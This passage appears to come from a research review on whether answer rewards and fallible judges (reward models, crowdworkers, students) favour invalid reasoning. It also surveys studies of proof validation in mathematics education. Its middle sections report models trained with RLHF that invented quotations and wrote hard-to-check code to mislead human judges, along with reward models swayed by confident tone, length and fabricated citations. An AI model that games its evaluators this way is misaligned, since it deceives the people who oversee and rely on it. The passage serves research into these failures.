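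Wen and colleagues applied both measures to Qwen2.5-32B and to a version of it that other researchers had trained with answer rewards, for values of K up to 1,024. The original model caught up on Pass@K as K grew, but the trained model kept a clear lead on CoT-Pass@K at every K on the 2024 and 2025 AIME papers. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because the competition took place after the model's pre-training data was collected, so the model can't have memorised the answers from that data.

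The gain didn't appear everywhere. On two easier benchmarks, the untrained model soon found solutions that the judge accepted, which left little room for improvement. Training brought no gain on Minerva, which contains many physics problems and free-form answers. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because the training used only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

One solution by the untrained model was correct through the kind of luck that the measure is meant to exclude. The AIME problem concerns rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The task is to find the greatest number that is less than the square of the diagonal BD for every such rhombus. The model assumed that the rhombus was a square with diagonal a, but put a corner at (a/2, a/2), which is too far from the centre by a factor of √2. The square that fits the hyperbola has BD²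 = 960, and the misplaced corner halved this to 480, the correct answer.

These results all depend on an AI judge, an 8-billion-parameter version of a DeepSeek model. It read each solution three times, and Wen and colleagues report results under three rules, which require it to accept a solution at least once, at least twice, or all three times. If the judge had a 30% chance of accepting an invalid solution on each reading and its errors were independent, the chance of it accepting that solution all three times would be only 2.7%. But the same model is likely to miss the same fault on each reading, so requiring three acceptances probably screens out fewer invalid solutions than independent errors would imply.

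Wen and colleagues checked the DeepSeek judge by hand on some of the hardest problems. Mang and colleagues tested their judge, Gemini, more broadly, and it accepted 462 of 555 valid solutions and 9 of 304 invalid ones (α = 0.83 and β = 0.03). These rates don't measure the accuracy of the DeepSeek judge, which is a much smaller model. If the DeepSeek judge is more likely to accept a full, orderly solution than a rough outline, part of the trained model's lead may come from presentation.

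Wen and colleagues also repeated the training and tracked the share of right-answer solutions that the judge rated as valid. This share rose from the earliest steps onward, on both easy and hard questions. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easy training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those solutions still contained faulty reasoning. On the hard questions, the share of right answers rose faster than the share of those answers with valid reasoning.

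So the 38% that annotators found in the Qwen3-4B model is consistent with this experiment, because training can improve reasoning and still leave many false positives. A rising valid share also doesn't mean that β is falling, since both rose in the earlier example where recalled answers succeed 70% of the time.

### Reasoning that the answer doesn't depend on

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, reached a less favourable conclusion with two different measures. One tests whether the model uses its written reasoning, and the other tests whether someone else could use it.

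For causal importance, they cut the reasoning off after each token in turn and force the model to answer at once. Let p_k be the probability it gives to its eventual answer after k tokens, and p_T the probability after all T tokens. Then:

causal importance = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero when they are the same. If a model gives its answer a probability of 90% before it writes anything and that probability never changes, causal importance is 0. If the probability is 10% for the first nine tenths of the reasoning and 90% for the rest, causal importance is about 0.48, with the divergence measured in bits.

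To test sufficiency, Yu and colleagues delete the answer wherever it appears in the reasoning and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini. That model uses the reasoning to produce an answer twice, once with the question and once without it. The reasoning scores 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. The researchers call the test permissive because reasoning can pass with some steps missing.

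Neither measure shows whether the reasoning is valid. Someone who cancels the 6s in 16/64 depends on that invalid step to get 1/4, and a reader who does the same also gets 1/4, so both scores could be high. A model that already knows the answer could also write a flawless proof with a causal importance near zero.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of 40 kinds of puzzle and exercise, rewarding correct answers. Causal importance fell on 19 of these tasks and sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, which means the model's answer was largely fixed before it began to reason. For one logic puzzle, a Llama model ended up writing only "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions.

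They then trained the model to answer the same tasks with no reasoning at all. Where both scores had ended below 0.15, the model did about as well without reasoning, averaging 5 percentage points better. Where at least one score had ended high, it did 18 points better with reasoning. Low scores therefore seem to indicate tasks that this model can learn without written reasoning. On such tasks, α and β are nearly equal, so the reward does little to favour valid arguments.

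This explains much of the conflict with Wen and colleagues. When Yu and colleagues trained the same small model on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. The difference between competition mathematics and puzzles therefore matters even with the same model. Among the puzzles, too, causal importance and sufficiency improved reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points.

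The model also matters. Sufficiency generally improved in a 7-billion-parameter version, but most tasks ended with low scores in a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Wen and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter model. Neither team applied the other's measures to its own solutions, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the measures.

Training on good examples first raised both scores substantially. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks with scores near zero and fine-tuned the model on 64 worked solutions by a stronger model, leaving out the final answers. After answer-rewarded training, causal importance reached about 0.4 and sufficiency about 0.65, compared with roughly 0.05 and less than 0.1 without the examples. Adding either score to the reward also raised both, without clearly reducing accuracy. These remedies make the reasoning more useful to the model and to a reader, but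 a reward for sufficiency would still reward invalid reasoning such as the cancelled 6s.

### Coherent steps

In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025), Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues looked for errors in individual steps. They trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and had GPT-4o label each solution for false premises, wrong rules, arithmetic slips and formatting errors. They call a solution coherent if it has none of these errors. They distinguish coherence from validity because a solution with no detected local errors may still fail to establish its conclusion.

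Coherence rose after training that rewarded right answers. On problems that both the untrained and trained models solved, the trained model was more coherent, at up to 96%. On problems that only the trained model solved, coherence rose from 0% to about 85%. This second comparison is less informative because a solution counts only if its answer is right, so the untrained model scores 0% by definition.

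The judge's unreliability weakens even this result. GPT-4o agreed with human labels only 57.8% of the time. The set had 100 error-free solutions and 25 with each of the four kinds of error, so labelling every solution error-free would have scored 50%. Part of the disagreement came from formatting errors, which GPT-4o often missed and which don't affect validity.

### Rewarding steps instead of answers

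Two studies from 2026 compare answer rewards with rewards for individual steps, and they point in different directions. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, used the same small model and word problems as Samineni and colleagues. Their step reward was the proportion of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for running much longer than the reference. They measured accuracy on the full test set of 1,319 questions, and the validity of the reasoning on 45:

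| Reward | Right answers | Valid reasoning (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33% | 25 |
| Answer only | 54% | 18 |
| Steps only | 64% | 10 |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61% | 27 |

The table in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* shows that step rewards alone gave the best accuracy but the least valid reasoning, although the paper's summary credits step rewards with better reasoning. This is probably because the reward is based on numbers that appear in the reference solution, whether or not the model explains where they come from or how they fit together. The solutions became long and often contradicted themselves. Even the proportion of steps that matched the reference fell, from 79% before training to 64% after.

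A small share of answer reward seems to have prevented this, but each row comes from a single training run, and the gap between 25 and 18 valid solutions could easily be chance. Samineni and colleagues found better reasoning after answer-rewarded training. The apparent conflict is hard to interpret, both because the gap may be chance and because they counted only solutions with right answers.

Computer code allows a cleaner test because a program's intermediate values are facts that can be checked. In *StepCodeReasoner*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked a 7-billion-parameter model to predict the output of short programs. They inserted print statements at points such as the end of a loop, and the model had to work out each printed value before giving the final output. A Python interpreter supplied the true values, so rewarding the intermediate steps required neither an AI judge nor a human-written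 reference solution.

| Model | Right intermediate values | Right final outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.2% | 75.2% |
| Worked examples, then answer reward | 66.3% | 84.5% |
| Worked examples, then step and answer rewards | 80.7% | 91.6% |

Here step rewards improved both the steps and the answers. The answer-rewarded model also had more accurate steps than the starting model, but it had first been trained on worked examples, so the reward may not have caused the improvement. Even with step rewards, about one in five intermediate values was wrong, although more than nine in ten final outputs were right.

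The two tasks differ in what a correct step requires. To predict a variable's value partway through a program, a model usually has to follow the program up to that point, and the interpreter detects wrong values. In a word problem, a model can write a number from the reference solution without deriving it. Even in the program task, the interpreter checks only the values, so a model that gives a bad reason for a correct value still earns the full step reward.

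## What do judges reward when they cannot check the argument?

Few judges can check an argument as directly as a Python interpreter checks a variable's value. A judge may lack the document that the argument quotes, the time to read it, or the skill to recognise a faulty step. The best-known experiment on how preference training exploits these limits used a reward model that lacked information and people who lacked time, and researchers dispute what its results mean.

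### The "mislead humans" experiment

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examines whether preference training makes a model's wrong answers harder to detect. (A different Wen led the work on answer-rewarded training.) RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the classic form of preference training.

In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model received a question about a long story with two possible answers, and had to choose one and argue for it. In the programming task, a DeepSeek model of the same size had to write a Python program. Both tasks have reliable answer keys. Several readers without a time limit had determined the answers to the reading questions, and each programming problem came with 34 tests on average.

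The rewards in training were less reliable. For the reading task, the team used two reward models in separate runs. One was trained on people's verdicts on arguments of this kind, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. The team chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked each program with only 2.4 simple tests on average.

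People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. In the reading task, 35 freelancers had the full story and three minutes per question. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
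|---|---|---|---|
| Change in outputs accepted | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| All verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models barely improved at the tasks, and *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that accuracy fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model. Yet judges' acceptance of wrong answers rose by 24.1 points in the first reading run and 18.3 points in programming. The team calculated these rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise.

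About half the answers on the reading task were right, so the gap between α and β is roughly 1 minus twice the share of wrong verdicts. The gap fell from 0.14 to −0.17 after training with the task-specific reward model, and from 0.18 to 0.04 with the general one. With the task-specific model, the judges became less accurate than chance, and using their verdicts as the reward would have favoured wrong answers.

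Here β covers only arguments for wrong answers, each of which must contain a false claim or a faulty step. The experiment doesn't measure how often people accept a bad argument for a right answer.

The judges' comments help explain how the trained models fooled them. One model, asked what redirecting money towards open-access journals would do, supported a wrong answer with invented quotations full of statistics, and a judge cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The starting model also invented evidence, but its inventions were sometimes irrelevant, and it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, whereas the arguments after training were more consistent.

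After training, the model's programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so judges relied more on tests. In one case, the starting model and the trained model both wrote incorrect programs. The trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The starting model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the first test the judge wrote.

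The judges used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they hadn't become lazier. Depending on the run, 71% to 90% of the judges made more errors after training, so the result doesn't come from a few gullible people.

The team also trained models on true correctness. Accuracy rose, and wrong acceptances rose far less than before. The reading model's explanations remained unconvincing, since they did not affect the reward, and judges often said they were unsure. The flawed reward therefore seems to have caused most of the effect.

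### The critique and the reply

In December 2025 Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reward in the original study was more flawed than it would be in realistic training. They read the code and found that neither reward model for the reading task received the story. Each model scored an argument using only the question, the two answers and the argument itself, so it could not distinguish a real quotation from an invented one.

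The model in training did receive the story, but the software cut it from an average of about 5,000 tokens to about 480. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each shortened story still contained enough information to settle the question, and it judged that 88.6% of the training examples did not. When they reran the original code, the model had little information to use and learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

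They then fixed the run that used the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process longer texts, and asked for the reasoning before the answer. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose with it.

This is strong evidence that the original pipeline was unusually easy to exploit. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human study, so it is unclear whether people would still be misled after the repair. They also did not repair the other reading run or the programming run. They found that the software had cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might encourage dense code, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

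The change of model or prompts must also have mattered, although they attribute the original effect entirely to the missing text. When they kept the new model and prompts but removed the text again, accuracy stayed near chance and no longer fell during training. So even without the text, there was no reward hacking by their definition, which requires accuracy to fall while the reward rises. But this test can't show whether the arguments were still becoming more persuasive. In the original human study, approval rose while accuracy hardly moved, and only a test with human judges could show whether that was happening again.

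In a reply that Chandna and colleagues published alongside their critique, Wen, Zhong and colleagues said the flawed rewards were part of the design. They wanted to know whether flawed supervision leads a model to mislead people, and they had not told the model to do so or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. They withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. They added that cutting texts short is common in popular training software and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They accept that intention is a matter of degree and that others might draw the line elsewhere.

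The reply is persuasive about intent but less so about realism. A hurried reader who has the story can still look up a suspicious quotation, but a reward model without the story can't check any. A judge's lack of time also doesn't explain why the model being trained should get too little text to answer the question, which removes the honest way to earn the reward. Being right hardly increased the reward in this pipeline, so the 24-point rise is probably too high as an estimate for ordinary preference training.

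Both sides of the dispute agree that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Chandna and colleagues themselves note that this has happened in real products trained on their users' reactions.

### Why plausibility is all that remains

A judge who cannot check an argument's grounds can reward only its plausibility. Suppose, for example, that a judge who cannot read the story accepts 70% of arguments that contain a quotation and 40% of those that don't. Half of the arguments for right answers contain a quotation, and so do half of the arguments for wrong answers, because the model makes up quotations when no real ones support its answer. The judge then accepts 55% of the arguments for right answers and 55% of those for wrong answers, so α and β are both 0.55.

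Under the formulas for answer-rewarded training, this judge's verdicts do not favour right answers. But arguments with a quotation get an average advantage of +0.30 and those without one get −0.30, so training makes quotations more common. Once every argument contains a quotation, the judge accepts 70% of arguments. The approval rate and the rate of wrong acceptances have then each risen by 15 percentage points, while accuracy hasn't changed.

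If right answers were easier to defend plausibly, the judge's verdicts would carry some information about truth. A model arguing for the true answer can quote the story at length and is less likely to contradict itself. Training weakens this signal as the model gets better at writing consistent arguments for either side. Giving the judge the story would help more, because the judge could then tell real quotations from invented ones.

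### Scoring a solution without its problem

A mathematical solution differs from an argument about a story in that most of its grounds are on the page. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested how much reward models for mathematics depend on the one thing that usually isn't in the solution, the problem statement. They had four reward models choose the best of several solutions while parts of the input were missing or wrong. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks, choosing from 16 solutions with the Skywork models and 8 with the Llama ones:

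| Input to the reward model | Skywork 1.5B | Skywork 7B | Llama, outcome | Llama, process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a single solution, no choice) | 64.4% | 64.4% | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| Problem and whole solution | 66.5% | 67.4% | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| Solution only | 66.1% | 67.2% | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| First half of the steps missing | 65.5% | 66.4% | 32.2% | 30.8% |
| Second half of the steps missing | 64.6% | 64.5% | 32.6% | 29.7% |
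| A different problem | 65.4% | 64.7% | 24.0% | 23.2% |

Removing the problem lowered performance by at most three points and changed the scores little. Removing steps from the solution changed the scores considerably, especially when only the final answer remained. Altering the numbers in the problem also had a large effect, especially on grade-school questions. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models' scores depend more on whether a text is coherent than on whether the solution follows from the problem.

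The results support a weaker version of this. Choosing with a reward model gained 2 to 3 points over a single solution for the Skywork models and 8 to 10 for the Llama models, and removing the problem reduced that gain by 7% to 29%. With a mismatched problem, both Llama models did slightly worse than a single solution. The mismatch wouldn't affect a judge that ignored the problem, so these models evidently compare the solution with the problem when there is one.

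Reward models can also manage without the problem for an innocent reason. A solution usually repeats the problem's numbers and mentions what it is trying to find, so a human marker could often judge it without seeing the problem. The marker would still miss an argument like The Converse, the student's nearly sound proof of the wrong theorem. Some reward models miss such mismatches even when given the problem. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports that of two step-scoring models, one failed to penalise solutions to a different question and the other missed invented reasoning, although both correctly ignored changes of wording.

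Xu and colleagues measured success by whether the final answer was correct, so their experiment can't show whether a reward model would score a valid solution higher than an invalid one with the same answer.

### Confidence and length

Judges who can't or don't check a claim often take the writer's confidence as a sign that it is true. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo showed this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023). They told language models to write either assertively or cautiously, then asked crowdworkers who hadn't seen those instructions to mark factual errors in the outputs. They also carefully marked a subset themselves.

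The crowdworkers missed more factual errors than the researchers did, and missed most in assertive text. They reported more errors in cautious text than in ordinary text, although the researchers found fewer there. Other crowdworkers' ratings of overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness. That correlation alone doesn't prove bias, since better answers may deserve a more confident tone. The comparison with the researchers' careful marking is better evidence because it shows errors that the crowdworkers overlooked.

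Reward models have a similar weakness. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including several of the best available, on questions about mathematics and general knowledge. They began some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A good judge would rank direct right answers first, then hedged right answers, then hedged wrong answers, and direct wrong answers last. All five reward models preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Hedging the right answer reduced their accuracy by 22.6% on average.

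A proof writer who admits that one step is unproved is hedging in this way. Fein and colleagues didn't test proofs, but a reward model with the same bias would give a higher score to a version of the proof that hid the gap.

Fein and colleagues partly removed the bias by averaging each reward model's internal activity on hedged answers, subtracting the average for direct ones, and removing the resulting direction from the model's activity when it scored new answers. The reward models then tended to score direct answers higher on questions where they ranked the options correctly, and hedged answers higher where they didn't. The models therefore contained some information about their own reliability that the bias had obscured.

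Length has a less predictable effect. Fein and colleagues had a model pad correct solutions to grade-school problems from an average of 171 words to 477, then tested whether reward models still ranked them above wrong solutions of about 184 words. After the padding, an older reward model ranked the correct solutions higher far more often, while several newer ones did so less often. The newer models' developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have produced a preference for short ones. This could lower the scores of valid proofs, which often need more words than plausible but invalid ones.

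Human voters still tend to favour longer answers. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 12,000 votes between answers from models that search the web. It added differences in length and other features to the Bradley–Terry formula and estimated a weight for each. The weight for length was 0.334, so a lead of one unit on the paper's normalised scale gives an otherwise equal answer a 58% chance of winning. The weight fell to 0.156 for simple factual questions. On *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, it was 0.141. These are correlations, and longer answers may also contain more of what people want.

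### Citations and explanations

Readers have to open a source to find out whether it supports the claim it is cited for. In a sample of about 800 conversations from Search Arena, a language model classified each citation as supporting, irrelevant or contradictory. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.285 in users' votes, and irrelevant ones had a weight of 0.273. Users apparently rewarded the presence of a citation and seldom checked it.

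Voters on SciArena were more discerning and clearly preferred citations that matched the claims. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people preferred fewer but more varied citations and penalised answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists. Readers can see that kind of mismatch without opening any of the sources, so this finding fits with the others in suggesting that people penalise the faults they can easily see.

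A judge that only counts sources would reward invented ones. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the sources exist. It chose the output of models that had been through preference training or similar stages over that of their base models 86% of the time, mainly because it contained more citations. Those models also invented far more citations than their base models when asked for sources. But Naboulsi didn't vary the reward during training, and the models may have been following the instruction to cite something, so the study doesn't prove that the reward caused the invented citations.

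Explanations can have the same effect as unchecked citations. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with a model's answers. They varied whether each answer was right and whether it came with an explanation or clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources also increased reliance on right answers, though by less, and reduced reliance on wrong ones.

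Inconsistent explanations also reduced reliance on wrong answers. Only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained an inconsistency, so this result is less certain. But it agrees with the experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, where self-contradictions exposed the starting model's bad arguments and training made them rarer.

People may also become more confident without judging much better. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 participants tried to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Seeing its explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

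### Lacking information, time or skill

Each shortage calls for a different remedy. Access to the source helps a judge who lacks information, as the clickable sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment did, but it does little for a judge who has no time to read it. The freelancers in the reading task had the story, but they had three minutes to read 5,000 tokens, which takes about fifteen. A careful reader could have answered the questions, since readers without a time limit had produced the answer key.

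The programming judges are harder to classify. Ten minutes may have been too short, or the students may not have been good enough at finding bugs. Wen, Zhong and colleagues didn't vary the time limit or the judges' ability, and they list ability as a limitation. Training can also make a sufficient time limit too short by making programs more tangled and therefore slower to check.

Missing information is usually the smallest of these problems when someone judges a proof, because the judge can see the theorem and every line of the argument, apart from any results cited from elsewhere. A reward model scoring arguments about a story it never received is therefore a poor comparison. The freelancers with three minutes are a closer match, and so are the two students who still accepted The Gap at the end of their interviews with Selden and Selden. Those students lacked only the skill to spot its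 faulty step.

An AI judge can read a whole proof in seconds, so its accuracy also depends mostly on skill. A mathematician who skims a proof could find the fault by rereading it, but extra time won't help a student who checks surface features, such as whether the algebra is correct, and not whether each line follows.

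## Why do students and other non-experts accept invalid arguments?

Most mathematics students have had little practice deciding whether a proof is valid. The proofs they read come from teachers and textbooks, so they reasonably assume those proofs are correct. Selden and Selden gave eight students four short arguments to judge and recorded what the students noticed and overlooked.

### Eight students and four arguments

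The eight students were an entire class at an American state university, four or five weeks into an introductory proof course. Each spent about an hour with the course's instructor. They first tried to prove the theorem themselves, and two succeeded. They then read the four arguments one at a time, thinking aloud, before rereading all four together. They could answer "unsure" until the final verdict.

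Besides the case proof, The Gap and The Converse, the students read an attempt that Selden and Selden call "Errors Galore". Its author treats odd and even values of n² separately and uses the letter n for two different numbers. The students' first and final verdicts on all four were:

| Argument | First: a proof | First: unsure | First: not a proof | Final: a proof | Final: not a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
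| Case proof (valid) | 5 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Errors Galore | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| The Gap | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| The Converse | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 |

Correct verdicts rose from 15 of 32 (47%) to 26 of 32 (81%). Selden and Selden compare the first figure to chance, which is a little harsh because nine of the initial verdicts were "unsure" and 15 of the other 23 were right. The final figure is also less impressive than it looks, because three of the four arguments were invalid and a student who rejected everything would have scored 75%.

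The share of students who accepted the valid proof (α) rose from 5 of 8 to 8 of 8. Wrong acceptances fell only from 8 of 24 to 6 of 24, so β fell from 0.33 to 0.25. Most of the improvement came from undecided students reaching a decision. The Converse accounts for all of the fall in wrong acceptances, while one more student accepted The Gap.

The students also had help from the instructor, who never told them whether an argument was a proof but answered general questions, suggested repairs to notation and kept them thinking when they might have stopped. One student, KC, at first thought The Converse was a proof. When the instructor asked whether she had finished, she began explaining the argument again, broke off, thought for 30 seconds and rejected it. A student working alone might never have reconsidered. The study covered only eight students, one class and one theorem, so the percentages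 are weak evidence about students in general, but the recordings still help show how students reach wrong verdicts.

Most of the faults the students found were local. In Errors Galore, five students objected to notation such as n² = 9n², and four noticed that the author had not expressed odd and even numbers correctly. Most spent considerable time on a garbled line in the odd case. The proof doesn't need that line, which leads only to the claim that n² is a multiple of 3, something the author had already assumed. The more serious problem is that the odd case never reaches any conclusion about n.

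A student called JB spent 15 minutes on this argument. He first rejected it because n² = 9n² made no sense to him. The instructor suggested that the author had meant to use a second letter, and JB eventually accepted the argument "after variable renaming".

Few students commented on the structure of an argument. Seven eventually rejected The Converse, but only the two who had proved the theorem themselves said that it proved the converse of the theorem. Writing a proof may have taught them where a proof has to start and finish, or they may simply have been the strongest students in the class. One of them also wrongly thought that Errors Galore proved the converse, apparently because it reminded her of a false start in her own proof.

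### Feeling that an argument makes sense

When the instructor asked how they read proofs, the students said they went step by step, checked that each line followed and read everything more than once. Several said they tried examples, though few did so in the interviews. In practice they relied heavily on whether an argument made sense to them.

That feeling is sometimes a good guide. KC got stuck at the faulty step in The Gap, tried to fill it in on paper and couldn't, so she doubted the argument. Another student, MM, rejected The Gap because she didn't understand the reasoning. But she accepted The Converse, and wrote that she found it the easiest of the four to understand. The algebra in The Converse is easy to follow, and a reader who has lost sight of the theorem feels no difficulty.

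A slightly larger study put numbers on this feeling. For *Validation of Mathematical Proofs* (2009), the Assessment & Evaluation Center for Inquiry-Based Learning in Mathematics at the University of Colorado interviewed 24 number theory students about ten arguments. Fourteen of them had taken an inquiry-based course and ten had not. They rated each argument from 1 to 5:

| | Inquiry-based: valid | Inquiry-based: invalid | Other course: valid | Other course: invalid |
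|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well they understood it | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| How convincing it was | 4.3 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| How well it explained the result | 4.0 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 3.4 |

Both groups felt that they understood the invalid arguments about as well as the valid ones. The students found the valid arguments more convincing, so they were not simply agreeing with whatever they could follow, but they still found the invalid ones fairly convincing on average. The students were volunteers and good at mathematics, so a typical class might do worse.

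These ratings suggest that if a developer asked such readers which of two arguments was clearer, their answers would contain almost no information about validity. Asking which was more convincing would give some information about it.

### Faults that are not on the page

A reader can check every line of an argument and still miss a fault in what it leaves out. To recognise The Converse, for example, a reader has to work out from the theorem what a proof should assume and what it should conclude. Selden and Selden (1995), in *Unpacking the Logic of Mathematical Statements*, had already found that students struggle with this. Over several years, they asked 61 students to restate informally worded calculus statements in explicit logical form. Only 8.5% of the attempts succeeded, and 5% when the wording came from real textbooks.

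A typical informal statement is "a function is continuous whenever it is differentiable". This means that for every function f, if f is differentiable, then f is continuous. A proof must therefore start from a differentiable function. A student who reads the sentence backwards will expect the proof to start from a continuous function, and will approve a proof of the wrong theorem. Selden and Selden argue that students who can't reliably restate theorems can't reliably check proofs of them either, though they did not test this directly. In their later study, the theorem was already in plain "if … then" form and half the class still initially accepted The Converse, which suggests that the difficulty is not limited to informal statements.

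They also describe a student who made this kind of mistake in his own work. He had to show that the product of two functions was increasing, given that both functions and both their derivatives were negative. He showed instead that the product was positive, which is true because both functions are negative, but a positive function needn't be increasing.

Authors also often leave out warrants, the reasons that connect one step to the next. According to *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* (Weber, 2008), the reader first works out which earlier statements are supposed to support the new one, then what general principle would lead from them to it. If the author hasn't stated the principle, the reader must infer it and ask whether it is true and whether other mathematicians would accept it without proof.

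Alcock and Weber tested this in *Proof Validation in Real Analysis* (2005) with a flawed argument that √n tends to infinity as n does. The argument establishes that √n is always less than √(n + 1), so the sequence is increasing, and then concludes that it tends to infinity. Both statements are true, but the inference relies on the unstated warrant that every increasing sequence tends to infinity. That warrant is false, because the sequence 1 − 1/n keeps increasing but never reaches 1.

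Of the 13 mathematics students who judged this argument, six rejected it, but only two of the six had a sound mathematical reason. The other four might reject a valid proof for the same poor reasons. Counting verdicts alone would suggest that three times as many students found the fault as actually did. Preference data have the same weakness because they also leave out the judge's reasons.

### Learning what a proof should look like

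Readers with less training often judge an argument by its appearance. Martin and Harel (1989), in *Proof Frames of Preservice Elementary Teachers*, asked 101 future primary school teachers to judge arguments for either a familiar or an unfamiliar true statement. More than half accepted a list of examples as a proof. More than 60% accepted a correct deduction, but 38% accepted an incorrect deduction for the familiar statement and 52% did for the unfamiliar one. The correctness of the deduction may therefore have made little difference to their judgments of the unfamiliar statement's proof.

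Over a third of these future teachers accepted both the examples and the correct deduction, so people who recognise a good proof may not have a standard that excludes bad ones. According to Weber, they were also influenced by layout, accepting flawed arguments in the two-column format of American school geometry, with statements on the left and reasons on the right, and rejecting valid proofs written as paragraphs.

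School pupils make a similar association between algebra and high marks. In *A Study of Proof Conceptions in Algebra* (2000), Healy and Hoyles surveyed almost 2,500 high-attaining 14- and 15-year-olds in England and Wales. When asked which of several arguments for the same statement was closest to what they would write themselves, the pupils tended to choose examples or explanations in words. When asked which would get the best mark, they tended to choose algebra, and many picked an algebraic argument that made no sense. The algebra may not have convinced them, since they were predicting a teacher's verdict. But their choices show that they had learned to associate marks with a style of writing, much as a reward model can learn to associate approval with length or a confident tone.

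Knuth (2002) interviewed 16 highly qualified practising high school teachers, and Weber reports that many of them were also prepared to accept flawed arguments as proofs.

University students do learn to reject some kinds of bad argument. In *Mathematics Majors' Perceptions of Conviction, Validity, and Proof* (2010), Weber gave ten arguments to 28 mathematics students who had completed a course on proof. Most rejected the argument from examples. They also judged deductive arguments by content rather than form, unlike Martin and Harel's future teachers. But they often accepted invalid deductions because they didn't notice the logical flaws. Stavrou's *Common Errors and Misconceptions in Mathematical Proving by Education Undergraduates* describes a study by Pfeiffer in which many first-year students also recognised that examples don't prove a general statement. In *Mathematics majors' perceptions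 of the admissibility of graphical inferences in proofs* (2015), Zhen, Mejia-Ramos and Weber found that most of the mathematics students they surveyed thought a proof shouldn't rely on how a graph looks.

A rule such as "examples are not enough" is easier to apply than a check of every inference, because a reader can see at a glance that an argument consists of examples. A deduction with one false warrant is harder to spot because it has the same layout and vocabulary as a valid one. The Colorado students showed the same pattern. Both groups recognised that a calculus argument based on appearances was not a proof, but students from the ordinary course more often gave full marks for rigour to a number theory argument with an invalid structure.

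Judges like these would have a low β on arguments from examples and a high β on faulty deductions. Rewarding a model based on their verdicts would discourage it from offering examples as proofs much faster than it would discourage deductions with a hidden gap.

### Believing the conclusion

A reader who already believes a theorem may also be less critical of its proof. Psychologists call this belief bias, and the standard demonstration comes from Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the Conflict Between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning*. They gave people short arguments with two premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion necessarily followed. Two of the invalid ones had the same logical form:

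- No addictive things are inexpensive, and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes.
- No millionaires are hard workers, and some rich people are hard workers, so some millionaires are not rich people.

The absurd conclusion about millionaires makes the fault easy to see. Both premises could be true even though every millionaire is rich. In the same way, both premises about cigarettes could be true if cigarettes were the only addictive things. Across three experiments, people accepted these shares of each kind of argument:

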